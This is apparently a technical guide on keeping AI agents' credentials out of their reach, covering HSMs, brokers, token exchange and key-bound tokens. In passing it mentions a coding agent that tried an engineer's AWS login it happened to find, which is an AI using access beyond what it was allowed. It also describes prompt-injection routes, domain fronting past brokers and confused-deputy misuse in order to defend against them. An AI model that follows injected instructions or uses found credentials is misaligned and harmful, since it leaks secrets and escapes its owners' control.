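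### FIPS 140-3 validation

HSM makers often advertise a certificate for FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs cryptographic operations. Independent laboratories test each module at one of four levels, and a joint US and Canadian program issues the certificates. From Level 2 up, the hardware must show, resist or respond to physical tampering. The HSMs that AWS KMS uses have Level 3 certificates, except in China.

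Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, lost their active status on 21 September 2026. Government agencies may keep using those modules, but only in existing systems, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late November, NIST listed 771 active certificates. They covered several products that could hold an agent's keys, including the AWS KMS HSM, Entrust's nShield 5s, Thales's Luna K7 and TPMs from STMicroelectronics.

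On 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed another 181 modules waiting for certification, including newer versions of the AWS HSM and Apple's Secure Key Store. A buyer who needs a certificate should check the exact version, because a certificate for an older version does not cover a newer one.

Few validated modules support signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, which matters for a key that should last many years. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that 14 of 854 records covered ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for such signatures. Six of the 14 were HSMs. Validation is also slow, as the widely used OpenSSL library added ML-DSA in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later.

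A certificate does not show that a company uses its keys safely. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that the tests do not cover the application that calls the module or the access control around it. Resolv's loss came from those parts, even though its key was in a service with Level 3 HSMs. Validated modules have also had serious flaws, such as ROCA, a fault in key generation that let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. A company with no legal duty to use validated modules can treat the certificate as a minimum when it buys an HSM, and should put more effort into the key policy.

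### Keys for many short-lived agents

A company that starts hundreds of agents a day would not want each of them to call an HSM for every signature. It can instead use the HSM to sign certificates, which are signed statements that link a public key to a name and an expiry date. Suppose it runs 500 agents a day, each for a few minutes, and each agent makes 300 signed calls:

1. The company creates a root key in an HSM. It uses this key about once a year, to certify an issuing key in a cloud key service.
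2. When an agent starts, its runtime generates a working key pair in memory. It sends the public key to an issuing program, along with evidence of what it is, such as an attestation report.
3. The issuing program checks the evidence. It then has the issuing key sign a certificate that names the agent and the services it may call, and that expires after 15 minutes.
4. The agent signs its calls with the working key. Each service checks the signature, the agent's certificate and the root key's certificate for the issuing key.

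The key service now makes 500 signatures a day instead of 150,000. This saves only about $2 a day at AWS's prices. More importantly, the agent does not have to wait for the key service at each call, and no agent needs permission to use a valuable key.

A thief who copies a working key can use it for at most 15 minutes if the issuing program requires fresh evidence before certifying another key. If the program accepts the old working key as evidence, the thief can keep renewing the certificate indefinitely.

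The issuing key needs the strictest policy. Anyone who can request signatures from it can certify a key they generated on their own computer, and then use that key from there. Only the issuing program should have permission to request signatures, and it should refuse to issue long-lived certificates. The root key can stay disconnected for most of the year, so that the company can still certify a new issuing key if an attacker misuses the old one.

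### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Some agents make payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which a valid signature is enough to move money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares the signing key to a bearer asset because anyone who can sign with it controls the funds. No bank can reverse the payment. A single successful prompt injection could therefore empty a wallet before anyone has time to respond.

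A threshold wallet requires more than one party to sign each payment. In a two-of-three wallet, the agent's runtime could hold one share of the private key, a separate policy server the second, and the owner the third, kept offline as a backup. The policy server helps sign only if the payment meets the owner's rules. An attacker who controls the agent can request a payment of $10,000, but if the limit is $50, the policy server will not sign. The ledger receives an ordinary signature, so this works even on blockchains that support only simple accounts.

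A session key is a temporary key with limits that the wallet enforces. It requires a programmable wallet, such as one built to the ERC-4337 standard, which allows payments to be authorized without the main key. The owner uses the main key to register a session key with the wallet, along with rules such as a maximum of $50 per payment and $200 in total, three approved recipients and an expiry after one day. The wallet's program on the blockchain rejects any payment that breaks these rules.

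Neither a thief with a copy of the session key nor a resident attacker can take more than the $200 limit, and they can send it only to the approved recipients. This is an advantage over hardware alone. Resolv's issuing program had no limit of this kind. However, the owner has to predict what the agent will need, and a flaw in the wallet's program could let an attacker evade the rules.

The two methods also work together. The owner can protect the main key with threshold signing and give the agent only a session key.

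### The Agent Authenticator

Most agents have to sign in to ordinary services rather than to a blockchain, and people increasingly sign in to these services with passkeys. A passkey is a private key, often kept in secure hardware, that works for only one website. The browser identifies the site requesting the signature, so a fake login page at another address can't get a signature that the real site would accept. An agent can't use a passkey without a person, who has to confirm each use with a gesture such as touching a fingerprint reader.

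Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, adapts passkeys for agents. Ganesan has not fully built the design and reports no measurements of its speed, cost or ease of use.

The design treats the agent, and every program it starts, as untrusted. A separate signing process, the authenticator, runs with different privileges and keeps its keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each agent-service pair. The runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action, but it cannot choose the address named in the signature. If an email leads the agent to a fake login page, the authenticator has no key for that address. This protection does not rely on the model's judgment, which the phishing tests showed to be poor.

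Services can set requirements according to four assurance levels, so they don't have to interpret every manufacturer's attestation format:

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or replaced by a cloud workload identity alone |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM or Secure Enclave |
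| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime |

A registry could, for example, demand AL2 and a person's approval for every publication.

Before an agent can use a key, a person has to sign a mandate, which sets out what the agent may do. The mandate names the agent's key, the authenticator and its minimum assurance level, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also states whether the agent may pass on part of its authority. The person signs a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey, so existing phones and laptops work without modification.

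A call then proceeds as follows:

1. The service sends a nonce.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate is current and permits this action at this service.
3. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device. The person's passkey signs that one action, and the approval cannot be reused.
4. The authenticator signs the service's address, the nonce, the action, a hash of the mandate, the assurance level and a counter that rises with every signature.
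5. The service checks all of this and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. If the counter has not risen, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.

An agent that starts another agent can give it only a narrower mandate, with no new services or actions, no later expiry and no lower assurance level. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each request it approves or refuses. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. An administrator could stop the authenticator, but that would leave a visible gap in the record.

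Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked Comment and Control, the Nx attack and Shai-Hulud, and would have limited the damage in the GitHub MCP case. These are judgments, not test results, and they assume that services adopt the design. If a service does not, the authenticator can get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model. Meanwhile, malware can still steal any old token left in a file.

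The hardest problem is identifying which program is requesting a signature. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove this, so the authenticator checks in software whether the program descends from one the authenticator launched. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. The check also seems to have a simpler gap, because a malicious installer run by the agent itself would descend from a permitted program and could pass. The mandate and the approval step would then be the only remaining limits.

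Approval can fail because people who receive many requests may stop reading them. In the release agent's case, a summary such as "publish version 2.4 of this package" also wouldn't reveal the extra file added through a stranger's bug report, so the person approving the release would need to see the list of changed files.

### Moving the release agent's keys

The release agent can benefit from hardware without the full design. The company can now keep the token-signing key in an HSM, through its cloud key service, and the workload key in a TPM on the build server. It should generate both keys inside the devices rather than import the old ones, which someone may already have copied, and make the services stop accepting the old keys.

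If the company let the deployment role read the signing key only so that it could install the key on the login service's servers, the role no longer needs any access, because the login service can now request signatures directly. The effect on the reachable set depends mainly on whether the company removes that permission:

| Workload key | Deployment role's access to the signing key | Copy theft at the start | Resident attacker |
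|---|---|---|---|
| In a file | Can read it | 27 | 27 |
| In a file | Can request signatures | 27 | 27 |
| In a file | None | 6 | 6 |
| In a TPM | Can request signatures | 2 | 27 |
| In a TPM | None | 2 | 6 |

An HSM alone leaves the total at 27 if the deployment role is allowed to request signatures. A resident attacker can have tokens signed for all 20 services, and a thief with a copy of the workload key can do the same unless the key policy blocks requests from outside the company's network. The HSM does shorten the theft, because the attacker can't get new tokens once the company removes their access. If the role has no access to the signing key, the total falls to 6.

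The figure of 6 also depends on where the deployment role can install software. If the role can change the server that runs the login service, a resident attacker can install a program there and use the login service's permission to request signatures. The attacker could then reach the 20 services again. The company therefore has to exclude that server from the deployment role or require a person to approve every change to it.

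## Managing secrets so that the agent never sees them

Hardware can't protect a password or API key this way, but the company can decide which program holds the secret and for how long. A gateway already adds the language model's API key to the release agent's requests. The company now wants to handle the agent's other tokens the same way and replace the permanent database password with one that expires.

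### How a secrets manager issues a secret

A secrets manager stores secrets in encrypted form and issues them in four steps:

1. The program proves its identity. The release agent, for example, signs a nonce with its workload key.
2. The secrets manager looks up the policy for that identity and refuses any secret that the policy does not list.
3. It returns the secret with an expiry time.
4. It logs the program's name, the secret's name and the time, but not the secret.

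A secret's expiry time protects the company only if the secret stops working at that time. A program that has read a permanent database password can use it until someone changes it, even if the secrets manager gave it an earlier expiry date.

Secrets created on demand solve this problem. The company gives the secrets manager an administrator's account on the release database. When the release agent asks for access, the secrets manager creates a new database user with a random password and deletes that user an hour later. A copied password is useful for an hour at most. Since each job has its own user, the database's log also shows which job made each change. Some databases keep existing connections open after their user is deleted, so the secrets manager has to close those too.

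The same method works for cloud sessions and for any service that lets a program create and delete credentials. T. Devon Artis recommends a default lifetime of five minutes for agents' tokens. A 15-minute token used for a two-minute task stays valid for 13 minutes after the task ends. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) calculates that if 100 agents each run 1,000 such tasks a day, their tokens stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours after the tasks end. However, an agent running two-minute tasks one after another can complete at most 720 a day, so the true maximum is 15,600 hours.

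### Workload identity

Logging in to the secrets manager with a stored password has the same weakness as keeping the workload key in a file. With workload identity, the platform that runs the program vouches for it, so the program needs no stored password:

1. The platform, such as a cloud provider or a build service, signs a statement that names the program, the intended recipient and an expiry time a few minutes away.
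2. The program sends this statement to the secrets manager.
3. The secrets manager checks the signature with the platform's public key. It then looks for a matching rule, such as one that lets the release job have a database account.
4. If it finds one, it issues the secret.

Some services accept the platform's statement directly. Package registries call this trusted publishing, and Ganesan uses it in the Agent Authenticator design. If the registry supported it for the company's build system, the company could delete the release agent's 90-day publishing token, which a worm like Shai-Hulud would look for.

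Companies sometimes leave a stored password in place by accident. HashiCorp's tutorial *Vault Agent* covers a helper program that logs in to the secrets manager Vault. The tutorial's example uses a login token in a file as a placeholder and refers readers to other login methods, including ones for AWS and the container system Kubernetes. Anyone who copies the example unchanged leaves a credential on disk.

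SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities that works across platforms. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the security training organization SANS, proposes giving each agent a SPIFFE certificate tied to its runtime environment. The environment would have to pass new checks periodically. Artis would give every run of an agent its own identity, recording the run's task and the program that started it.

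Workload identity usually identifies a machine, container or job, not an individual program inside it. Cloud platforms commonly provide the statement or temporary credentials at a fixed local address, so a malicious package in the agent's container can fetch them too. The company should block the agent's container from reaching that address. Ganesan also points out that these systems have no step for human approval and are poorly suited to developers' laptops.

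### Three ways to deliver a secret

The simplest way to supply a secret is to put it in the agent's environment. HashiCorp's *Vault Agent's Process Supervisor mode* explains that Vault Agent can start a program with secrets in its environment variables and, by default, restart it when a secret changes. This leaves no copy on disk, but if the program is the agent runtime, its child processes normally inherit the secrets. A restart may also interrupt the agent mid-task.

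The company could instead give the secret to one tool's process, such as the MCP server that queries the database. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on an agent platform, recommends this for standard integrations. The tool needs its own user account, because on Linux a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs running under the same account. It should also offer only specific functions, because a tool that runs any command it receives could be told to print its own password.

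For unusual cases, *IACT* suggests that the agent build a temporary web application where the user types the secret. The application keeps the secret in memory and erases it when it closes. This is risky if the agent has read untrusted text, because a prompt injection could make the agent write one that sends the secret to an attacker.

The third way is a credential broker, a separate program that adds the secret to the agent's outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one at a healthcare company, where an audit had found credentials in shell settings, world-readable configuration files and .env files. The company now runs a small proxy beside each agent's container. The agent sends a request to a local address, and the proxy adds the API key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot read the key.

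| Theft route | Agent's environment | One tool's process | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone commits a file containing the secret | Closed if no file holds it | Closed if no file holds it | Closed if no file in the project holds it |
| A prompt injection makes the agent reveal the secret | Open | Closed if the tool never returns it | Closed if no response contains it |
| The agent runs a malicious package | Open | Closed if the tool has its own account or container | Closed if the broker has its own account or machine |
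| The agent signs in to a false page | Open | Closed if the tool's destination is fixed | Closed, because the page gets no real secret |
| An attacker steers the agent into misusing the secret | Open | Open | Open |

### One request through a broker

Suppose the release agent uploads a package. The company has replaced the registry token in its configuration file with a placeholder, a meaningless string that the upload program can read in place of the token.

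1. The upload program opens a connection to the registry. A firewall lets the agent's container reach only the broker, so the connection goes there.
2. The broker looks for a rule for this destination. If it finds none, it refuses the connection.
3. The broker decrypts the request. To do this, it presents its own certificate for the registry's address, which the upload program accepts because the company has told the container to trust the broker's certificates.
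4. It checks that the request is an upload of the permitted package.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. It opens a second encrypted connection, checks the registry's genuine certificate and forwards the request.
7. It removes any copy of the token from the response, logs the call and passes the response back.

Lens' *Credential Bindings*, documentation for a commercial agent platform, describes much the same sequence up to the step that adds the secret. The rules can be specific. In an example from fnox, a tool for managing secrets, the broker adds a GitHub token only to the authorization header, and only for three types of request to addresses under one repository.

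Step 3 is the hardest to set up. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, as Node.js's built-in fetch function does by default. If the firewall blocks direct connections, those programs fail. Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool that runs outside the agent's container and makes the authenticated call itself. This avoids decrypting traffic, but the company needs a tool for each service.

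*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype broker that also checks the structure of a request's body and rejects authorization headers supplied by the agent. When scripted prompts asked for an API key, two systems that gave the agent the key exposed it every time. CapSeal never exposed it, as expected, because its agent had no key to reveal. The broker added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request on local test servers. A broker on another machine would add more, but probably little compared with a language model's response time.

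A broker that only replaces text in web requests cannot handle all of the release agent's credentials. Databases generally use other protocols, and many cloud services expect a signature computed from the secret. The company therefore gives database access and the deployment role to two small tools with their own accounts, and puts the code-host, registry and chat tokens in the broker. The company also has to restrict use of the workload key to the broker and these tools. Otherwise an attacker in the runtime could use it to log in to the secrets manager and read the secrets.

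With these changes, an attacker who copies the runtime's contents gets none of the agent's credentials at any point in a run. An attacker who remains in the runtime can still use all five service credentials through the broker and the tools, but cannot take them away.

### What current agent products do

Several large providers now offer brokers. On Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service, a company stores a key in a vault under the name of an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment, holds only a placeholder. At the network boundary, the platform adds the real key to requests bound for domains the company has allowed.

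The broker's protection depends on its settings, however. According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, a company can list up to 16 hosts for a key and choose whether the platform inserts it in headers, the body or both. The company can also choose "unrestricted", which lets the key go to any host the sandbox can reach but gives up much of the protection against false login pages. For MCP servers, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a stricter rule that ties each credential to one server address, which can't be changed later.

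OpenAI's *Shell* documents a similar feature for containers that OpenAI hosts. These containers have no outside network access by default. After an administrator approves a domain, a developer can attach a secret to it. The model and its programs see a name such as $API_KEY, and a separate component supplies the secret's value for approved destinations.

Docker Sandboxes runs the broker as a proxy on the developer's computer, outside the agent's sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy overwrites the authorization header, so the agent sees only a marker such as "proxy-managed". According to the guide, however, an add-on can set an option that passes real OAuth tokens into the sandbox, and some third-party agents store a real token there after a login. If the computer has an SSH agent, a program that holds SSH keys, Docker makes it available inside the sandbox. Programs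 in the sandbox can't copy the keys but can request signatures with them.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows separate the agent from both secrets and the power to make changes. They run agents in containers and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, route API tokens through trusted proxies and gateways outside those containers. GitHub says that by default the agent has no secrets and only read-only GitHub tools. The agent saves its proposed changes as files. After the content is checked, a separate job with its own permissions applies the types of change the workflow allows.

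### The credential wallet

The broker in these products sends passwords and tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, September 2026) proposes a similar component for verifiable credentials, called a credential wallet. The wallet holds the signed credentials and keys. An agent can ask it to prove something to a service, such as that the user has enough budget for a flight, but the agent cannot create a proof without the wallet or retrieve the credential from it.

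They make four recommendations:

- Run the wallet as a separate process that accepts only messages of fixed types.
- Use HMAC, a hash that needs a secret key, instead of an ordinary hash such as SHA-256. They don't give the reason, but anyone can guess a short value such as a birth date, hash it in the ordinary way and compare the results.
- Return the same message for every refusal. Otherwise an attacker could learn about the user's credentials or the wallet's rules by making many requests and comparing the answers.
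- Use BBS-2023, a signature method whose proofs look different each time, so that two services cannot link the user by comparing them.

Their proposal also lists six risks that remain:

| Remaining risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Many small disclosures together reveal a lot about the user | Limit the number of requests and ask the user to approve each proof |
| The proof passes through the model's context | Send it directly to the service and tell the agent only whether it passed |
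| The model obtains the service's nonce | Deliver the nonce another way, such as by QR code |
| Someone manipulates the user interface to change the wallet's rules | Confirm changes with a second factor on another channel |
| The wallet uses a credential that the issuer has revoked | Check the issuer's status list before signing |
| An unusual combination of claims identifies the user | Disclose as little as possible; cryptography cannot solve this |

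Subramanian and Sengupta do not test the design. In their worked example, the wallet runs in the user's browser, which seems weaker than the separate process they recommend, especially if an agent can control the same browser.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hartman gives an example from 2024 that didn't involve an AI agent. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' cloud accounts for security problems, had a flaw that could, under certain conditions, disclose one customer's findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

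A broker can be a confused deputy too, because it does not prevent an agent from misusing a credential without stealing it. If a stranger's bug report leads the release agent to package an extra file, the broker still adds a valid token to the upload.

Fixed destinations are the first defence, because they keep the broker from sending a secret to the attacker's server. But the attacker may also have access to an approved destination, as with GitHub in Comment and Control, and Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any approved domain. A broker that does not decrypt traffic also has to trust the host name that the client supplies. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it names an allowed host when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox has this limitation by default.

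An approved destination can also return the secret. The code example in OpenAI's documentation sends a dummy key to httpbin.org, a site that repeats the headers it receives, and asks the model to report what it sees. Unless something removes the key from the response, the key enters the model's context. OpenAI says raw values do not appear there but does not explain how it treats such a response.

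The broker can also check each request. An example from Cloudflare blocks and logs every request except GET, the type normally used for reading. This stops most changes, though a program can still hide stolen data in the address of a GET request. Checks on a request's structure can also miss a package with a malicious extra file, because it has the same structure as a normal one. Jin and colleagues did not show that their checks prevent misuse, since none of the systems they tested misused a credential, including those without a broker.

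In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. They scored eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25, before and after using the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the scores for prompt injection and for credentials with too many permissions fell only from 25 to 12 and from 20 to 15, respectively. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but they have little reason to understate their product's benefits.

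GitHub's separate job is a better defence against misuse because the agent cannot make the change itself. A person or program still has to recognize a bad change before the job applies it.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker that serves every agent is an attractive target. LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to send requests to language models, holds keys for dozens of AI services. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP compromised it and stole cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords. Hartman cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities.

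One way to limit the damage from a compromised broker is to run a separate broker for each agent, as in *Caging the Agents*, and give each only the secrets its agent needs. An attacker who breaks into one broker then gets only that agent's secrets. But if all the brokers run the same software, a single malicious update could compromise them all.

Hartman would instead divide the broker into two parts. One decides whether to grant a request but has no access to credentials, and the other creates short-lived tokens but acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who took over the first part would not directly obtain any secrets. But the second needs powerful credentials of its own, and an attacker who controlled it could use them without approval.

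Hartman's design also protects less against a steered agent than the article suggests. In the article's example, an agent has a 60-second token for reading monitoring data, and an attacker who takes over at that moment cannot reach the database because no database token exists yet. But the attacker could have the agent request one. The broker might refuse, depending on its policy, but the design approves low-risk requests automatically.

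Access to a broker also needs protection. Anthropic warns that anyone with a workspace's API key can start a session that uses the workspace's vaults. Someone who steals such a key, as happened to METR, could use the stored credentials without reading them. In April 2026, Pluto Security found that every process in a Managed Agents sandbox could read the token for the outgoing proxy, although the product was in beta and may have changed since. CapSeal avoids the need for a stored token by using the operating system to identify the process at the other end of a local connection.

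### When the broker fails

If the broker stops, so do the agents that depend on it. A wrong setting can have the same effect. Kenney and colleagues connected their broker to FRED, an economic data service that requires the key in the web address. The broker put the key in a header instead, so FRED rejected the call, though no secret leaked.

Giving each agent its own broker limits an outage to that agent, and a second copy of each broker can take over if the first fails. A broker can also keep secrets in memory in case the secrets manager is unavailable. By default, Docker's broker keeps secrets for 55 minutes after fetching them from another program, so it may keep using an old secret for that long after someone replaces it. Infisical, which sells a secrets manager with a built-in broker, says its proxy applies a new value within a minute.

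The broker should refuse requests it cannot check, as CapSeal does when its external policy service does not respond. The company also needs to decide in advance that releases will wait during an outage. Otherwise, someone under pressure may paste the real token into the agent's settings, where it may stay long after the broker recovers.

### Testing the arrangement

The company can test for leaks with a marked secret, a long random string that appears nowhere else. It registers the string with the broker as the token for a test service that it controls. It then runs an ordinary release, asks the agent to print all its credentials, and plants the same request in a test bug report. Afterwards it searches for the string in:

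- the requests sent to the language model
- the agent's logs, saved conversations and memory
- the environment of every process the agent started
- the files in its container, including the finished package

The search should also cover common encodings of the string, such as base64, because an agent or an attacker may have converted it. The test passes only if the search finds nothing in any of these places and the test service received the string. Without the second condition, a broker that sent nothing would pass.

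Kenney and colleagues used the same principle on 27 September 2026. A program inside their sandbox made a successful authenticated call to GitHub without having a key. The key was not in any of the 20 environment variables, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Three sites that send back the headers they receive showed no key, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no key. Two addresses where cloud platforms provide credentials did not respond. All 16 scored checks had the expected result.

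That is a small test by the product's own maker, and it left out some likely failures, such as an approved service that redirects the caller to another address or one that an attacker controls. The company should add both to its own tests. It should also have the test service repeat the marked secret in a normal response and in an error message. Finally, it should try a forbidden path, a request larger than the rules allow and a release with the broker switched off.

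The company can also plant canary credentials, which are fake credentials that no task requires. Under Hartman's design, any attempt to use one makes the broker revoke all of the agent's active credentials and alert the security team. The alarm could go off without an attacker, because agents sometimes try whatever login they find, as the coding agent did with the engineer's AWS login. Hartman therefore goes too far in calling such an attempt an unambiguous sign of compromise. The company would still want to know about it, because an agent that tries unknown credentials might do the same with a real one.

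## Limiting what an agent can obtain while it runs

Even with the broker in place, an attacker who steers the release agent can use all five service credentials, because the policy allows each of them at any point in any job. The company can narrow this access by deciding whether to allow each request when the agent makes it.

### Six questions for each request

Suppose the agent asks to install version 2.4 of the package on the company's servers. The software that grants access, such as the secrets manager or an authorization server, should check six things before approving the request.

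| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Run 812 of the release agent | The build platform's signed statement about the job |
| For which task? | Releasing version 2.4 | The internal website where the developer requested the release |
| Against which ceiling? | Installing packages on the application servers | A policy file that the agent cannot change |
| Who approves? | The release manager | A signature from the manager's passkey |
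| For how long? | 15 minutes | The authorization server |
| Bound to which key? | A key that the broker keeps in the TPM | The broker's signature on the request |

None of these answers comes from the model. It can give a reason for requesting a credential, but that reason may come from a stranger's bug report that the model has read.

The ceiling is the largest set of permissions that any run of this agent may receive. If R is the set of permissions the agent requests, T the set its task needs and C the ceiling, the agent should get only the permissions in all three sets, R ∩ T ∩ C. If a prompt injection makes the agent also request access to the login server, R grows, but the agent's granted permissions stay the same.

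Nobody should be able to increase an agent's maximum permissions during a run. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, records of past activity can show that the permissions for a type of task are too broad or too narrow. A person reviews the proposed change, which then applies only to later tasks.

### Token exchange

OAuth's token exchange extension (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another with different limits. The new token can name both the user who asked for the work and the program doing it, which OAuth calls the actor.

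In the release agent's case, the internal website gives the job a token that identifies the developer. When the agent wants to install the package, the broker sends the authorization server this request:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange | Asks for an exchange |
| subject_token | The developer's token | Identifies the user |
| subject_token_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token | Gives the format of the developer's token |
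| actor_token | The platform's statement about run 812 | Identifies the agent |
| actor_token_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt | Gives the format of the statement |
| audience | deployment-tool | Names the service that will receive the new token |
| scope | install:app-servers | Names the permission |

The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy. Its response contains the new token and states its type, its scope and its lifetime of 900 seconds. The token itself contains these claims:

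| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| sub (user) | developer-17 |
| act (actor) | release-agent/run-812 |
| aud (audience) | deployment-tool |
| scope | install:app-servers |
| exp (expiry) | 15 minutes after issue |
| cnf (confirmation) | A fingerprint of the broker's public key |

The broker presents the token to the deployment tool, which checks it and opens the session with the cloud provider. If the broker had left out the actor token, the new token might have named only the developer, and the tool's log would not have shown that an agent did the work.

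The developer's token can also contain a claim called may_act, which names the program allowed to act for the developer. An authorization server that enforces this claim rejects exchange requests from any other program, so a thief who copies only the developer's token cannot exchange it for a deployment token.

Token exchange is also useful when a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server has to call another service. MCP forbids the server from passing on the client's token, so the server needs a separate token for the second service.

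### Narrowing at each handover

RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether a new token may permit more than the old one, so the company has to add its own limits. If Sᵢ is the token's scope after i exchanges and eᵢ is its expiry time, every exchange should satisfy Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ and eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ. Without the limit on expiry, an agent could exchange a 15-minute token for a new one every 14 minutes and keep its access indefinitely.

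Suppose the release agent is allowed to read the repository, create release tags and install packages, and it starts a second agent to run tests. The test agent gets a ten-minute token for reading the repository. If it requests permission to install packages, the authorization server denies the request because nobody gave the test agent that permission.

Many coding agents cannot give a test agent and a release agent different permissions within the same task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task gives both agents the same authority. The test agent would then have the release agent's permissions while running code from outside projects.

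A token can record earlier actors by nesting one act claim inside another. Under RFC 8693, however, services are to base their decisions only on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard for longer chains. Without one, a single company can still send every handover through the same authorization server, which can compare each new scope with the previous one. This doesn't help when the next agent belongs to another company with its own server.

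Even if the test agent has narrow permissions, an attacker who steers it can put instructions in its report, and the release agent may follow them with its own wider permissions. The runtime should therefore treat the report as untrusted text, although it comes from the company's own agent.

### Binding the token to a key

The cnf claim makes the deployment token key-bound. OAuth has two common ways to use it.

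The first is DPoP (RFC 9449), short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. It works in three steps:

1. The broker signs its token request with a private key and includes the public key. The authorization server puts the public key's fingerprint in the token.
2. For each call, the broker signs a new proof that contains the type of request, the address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token.
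3. The deployment tool checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint, and that the proof is recent and belongs to this call.

The other method, mutual TLS (RFC 8705), does the check when the encrypted connection opens. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but here the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, and the service compares that hash with the certificate used on the connection.

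The choice between mutual TLS and DPoP usually depends on the proxies between client and service. A proxy that decrypts traffic breaks the mutual TLS connection, so it has to hold the client's certificate and key. DPoP proofs can pass through a proxy unchanged as long as it doesn't alter the request's address. However, MCP requires the bearer token header, which mutual TLS keeps and DPoP replaces with its own.

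DPoP is designed for web requests. *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025) proposes a version for other protocols, which could help with databases.

A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, so the service cannot use it to verify which package the agent asked to install. An attacker with brief access to the key can also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later with the stolen token. The service can prevent this by requiring a nonce it has just issued. Neither DPoP nor the nonce stops an attacker who remains on the system and can get the broker to make the call.

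### Asking for more scope under MCP

MCP's step-up procedure lets a client request a token with broader permissions when a server refuses a call. The current rules for this procedure largely determine how many permissions an agent accumulates.

When a server refuses a client's first connection, the client should request the scopes listed in the refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under MCP, that list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a server publishes all its scopes, clients that follow this rule will request all of them.

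When a later call needs more scopes, the server should name all the scopes for that operation at once, so that the user doesn't have to sign in repeatedly. The client adds them to the scopes it has already requested. It should keep track of its attempts and retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

The requested set of scopes therefore grows with each step-up and never shrinks. Tabata explains that the July 2026 rules have clients keep earlier scopes because an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges along the way. This prevents a new token from breaking work in progress, but it leaves permissions in place after the agent no longer needs them.

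The authorization server can limit the permissions an agent gains while it runs. OAuth allows the server to grant less access than the client requested, and under MCP, clients can't assume they will receive a refresh token. If a company gives its agents short-lived access tokens and no refresh tokens, any added permissions expire within minutes.

Step-up authorization also does not establish that a person is present. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named delete_production_database with an administrator scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The call proceeds because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard way for the server to require fresh confirmation from the user, so the tool or the runtime has to include that check.

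### The same limits on verifiable credentials

An agent that can exchange a basic verifiable credential for a richer one needs similar limits. The issuer could replace the company's former 90-day publishing credential with one created for a single release that expires after ten minutes. The registry would then have less need to check a list of revoked credentials.

The issuer should specify the credential's audience by adding a claim that only this registry may accept it. Without that claim, the agent can present the same credential to any other service, because the registry's name in the agent's signature limits only that one presentation. The claim works only if other services check it and refuse the credential.

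The issuer needs rules of its own, enforced by ordinary software:

- It issues only the claims that its policy lists for this agent and task.
- It requires the agent to prove possession of its private key every time.
- It sets an expiry no later than that of the credential the agent presented.
- It does not give the agent permission to issue credentials to others.

The registry should also specify which issuers may make which claims. If it accepts publishing permissions for this package only from the company's publishing key, a thief who steals another issuing agent's key cannot use it to publish the package.

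### A grant for the task, on demand or for one step

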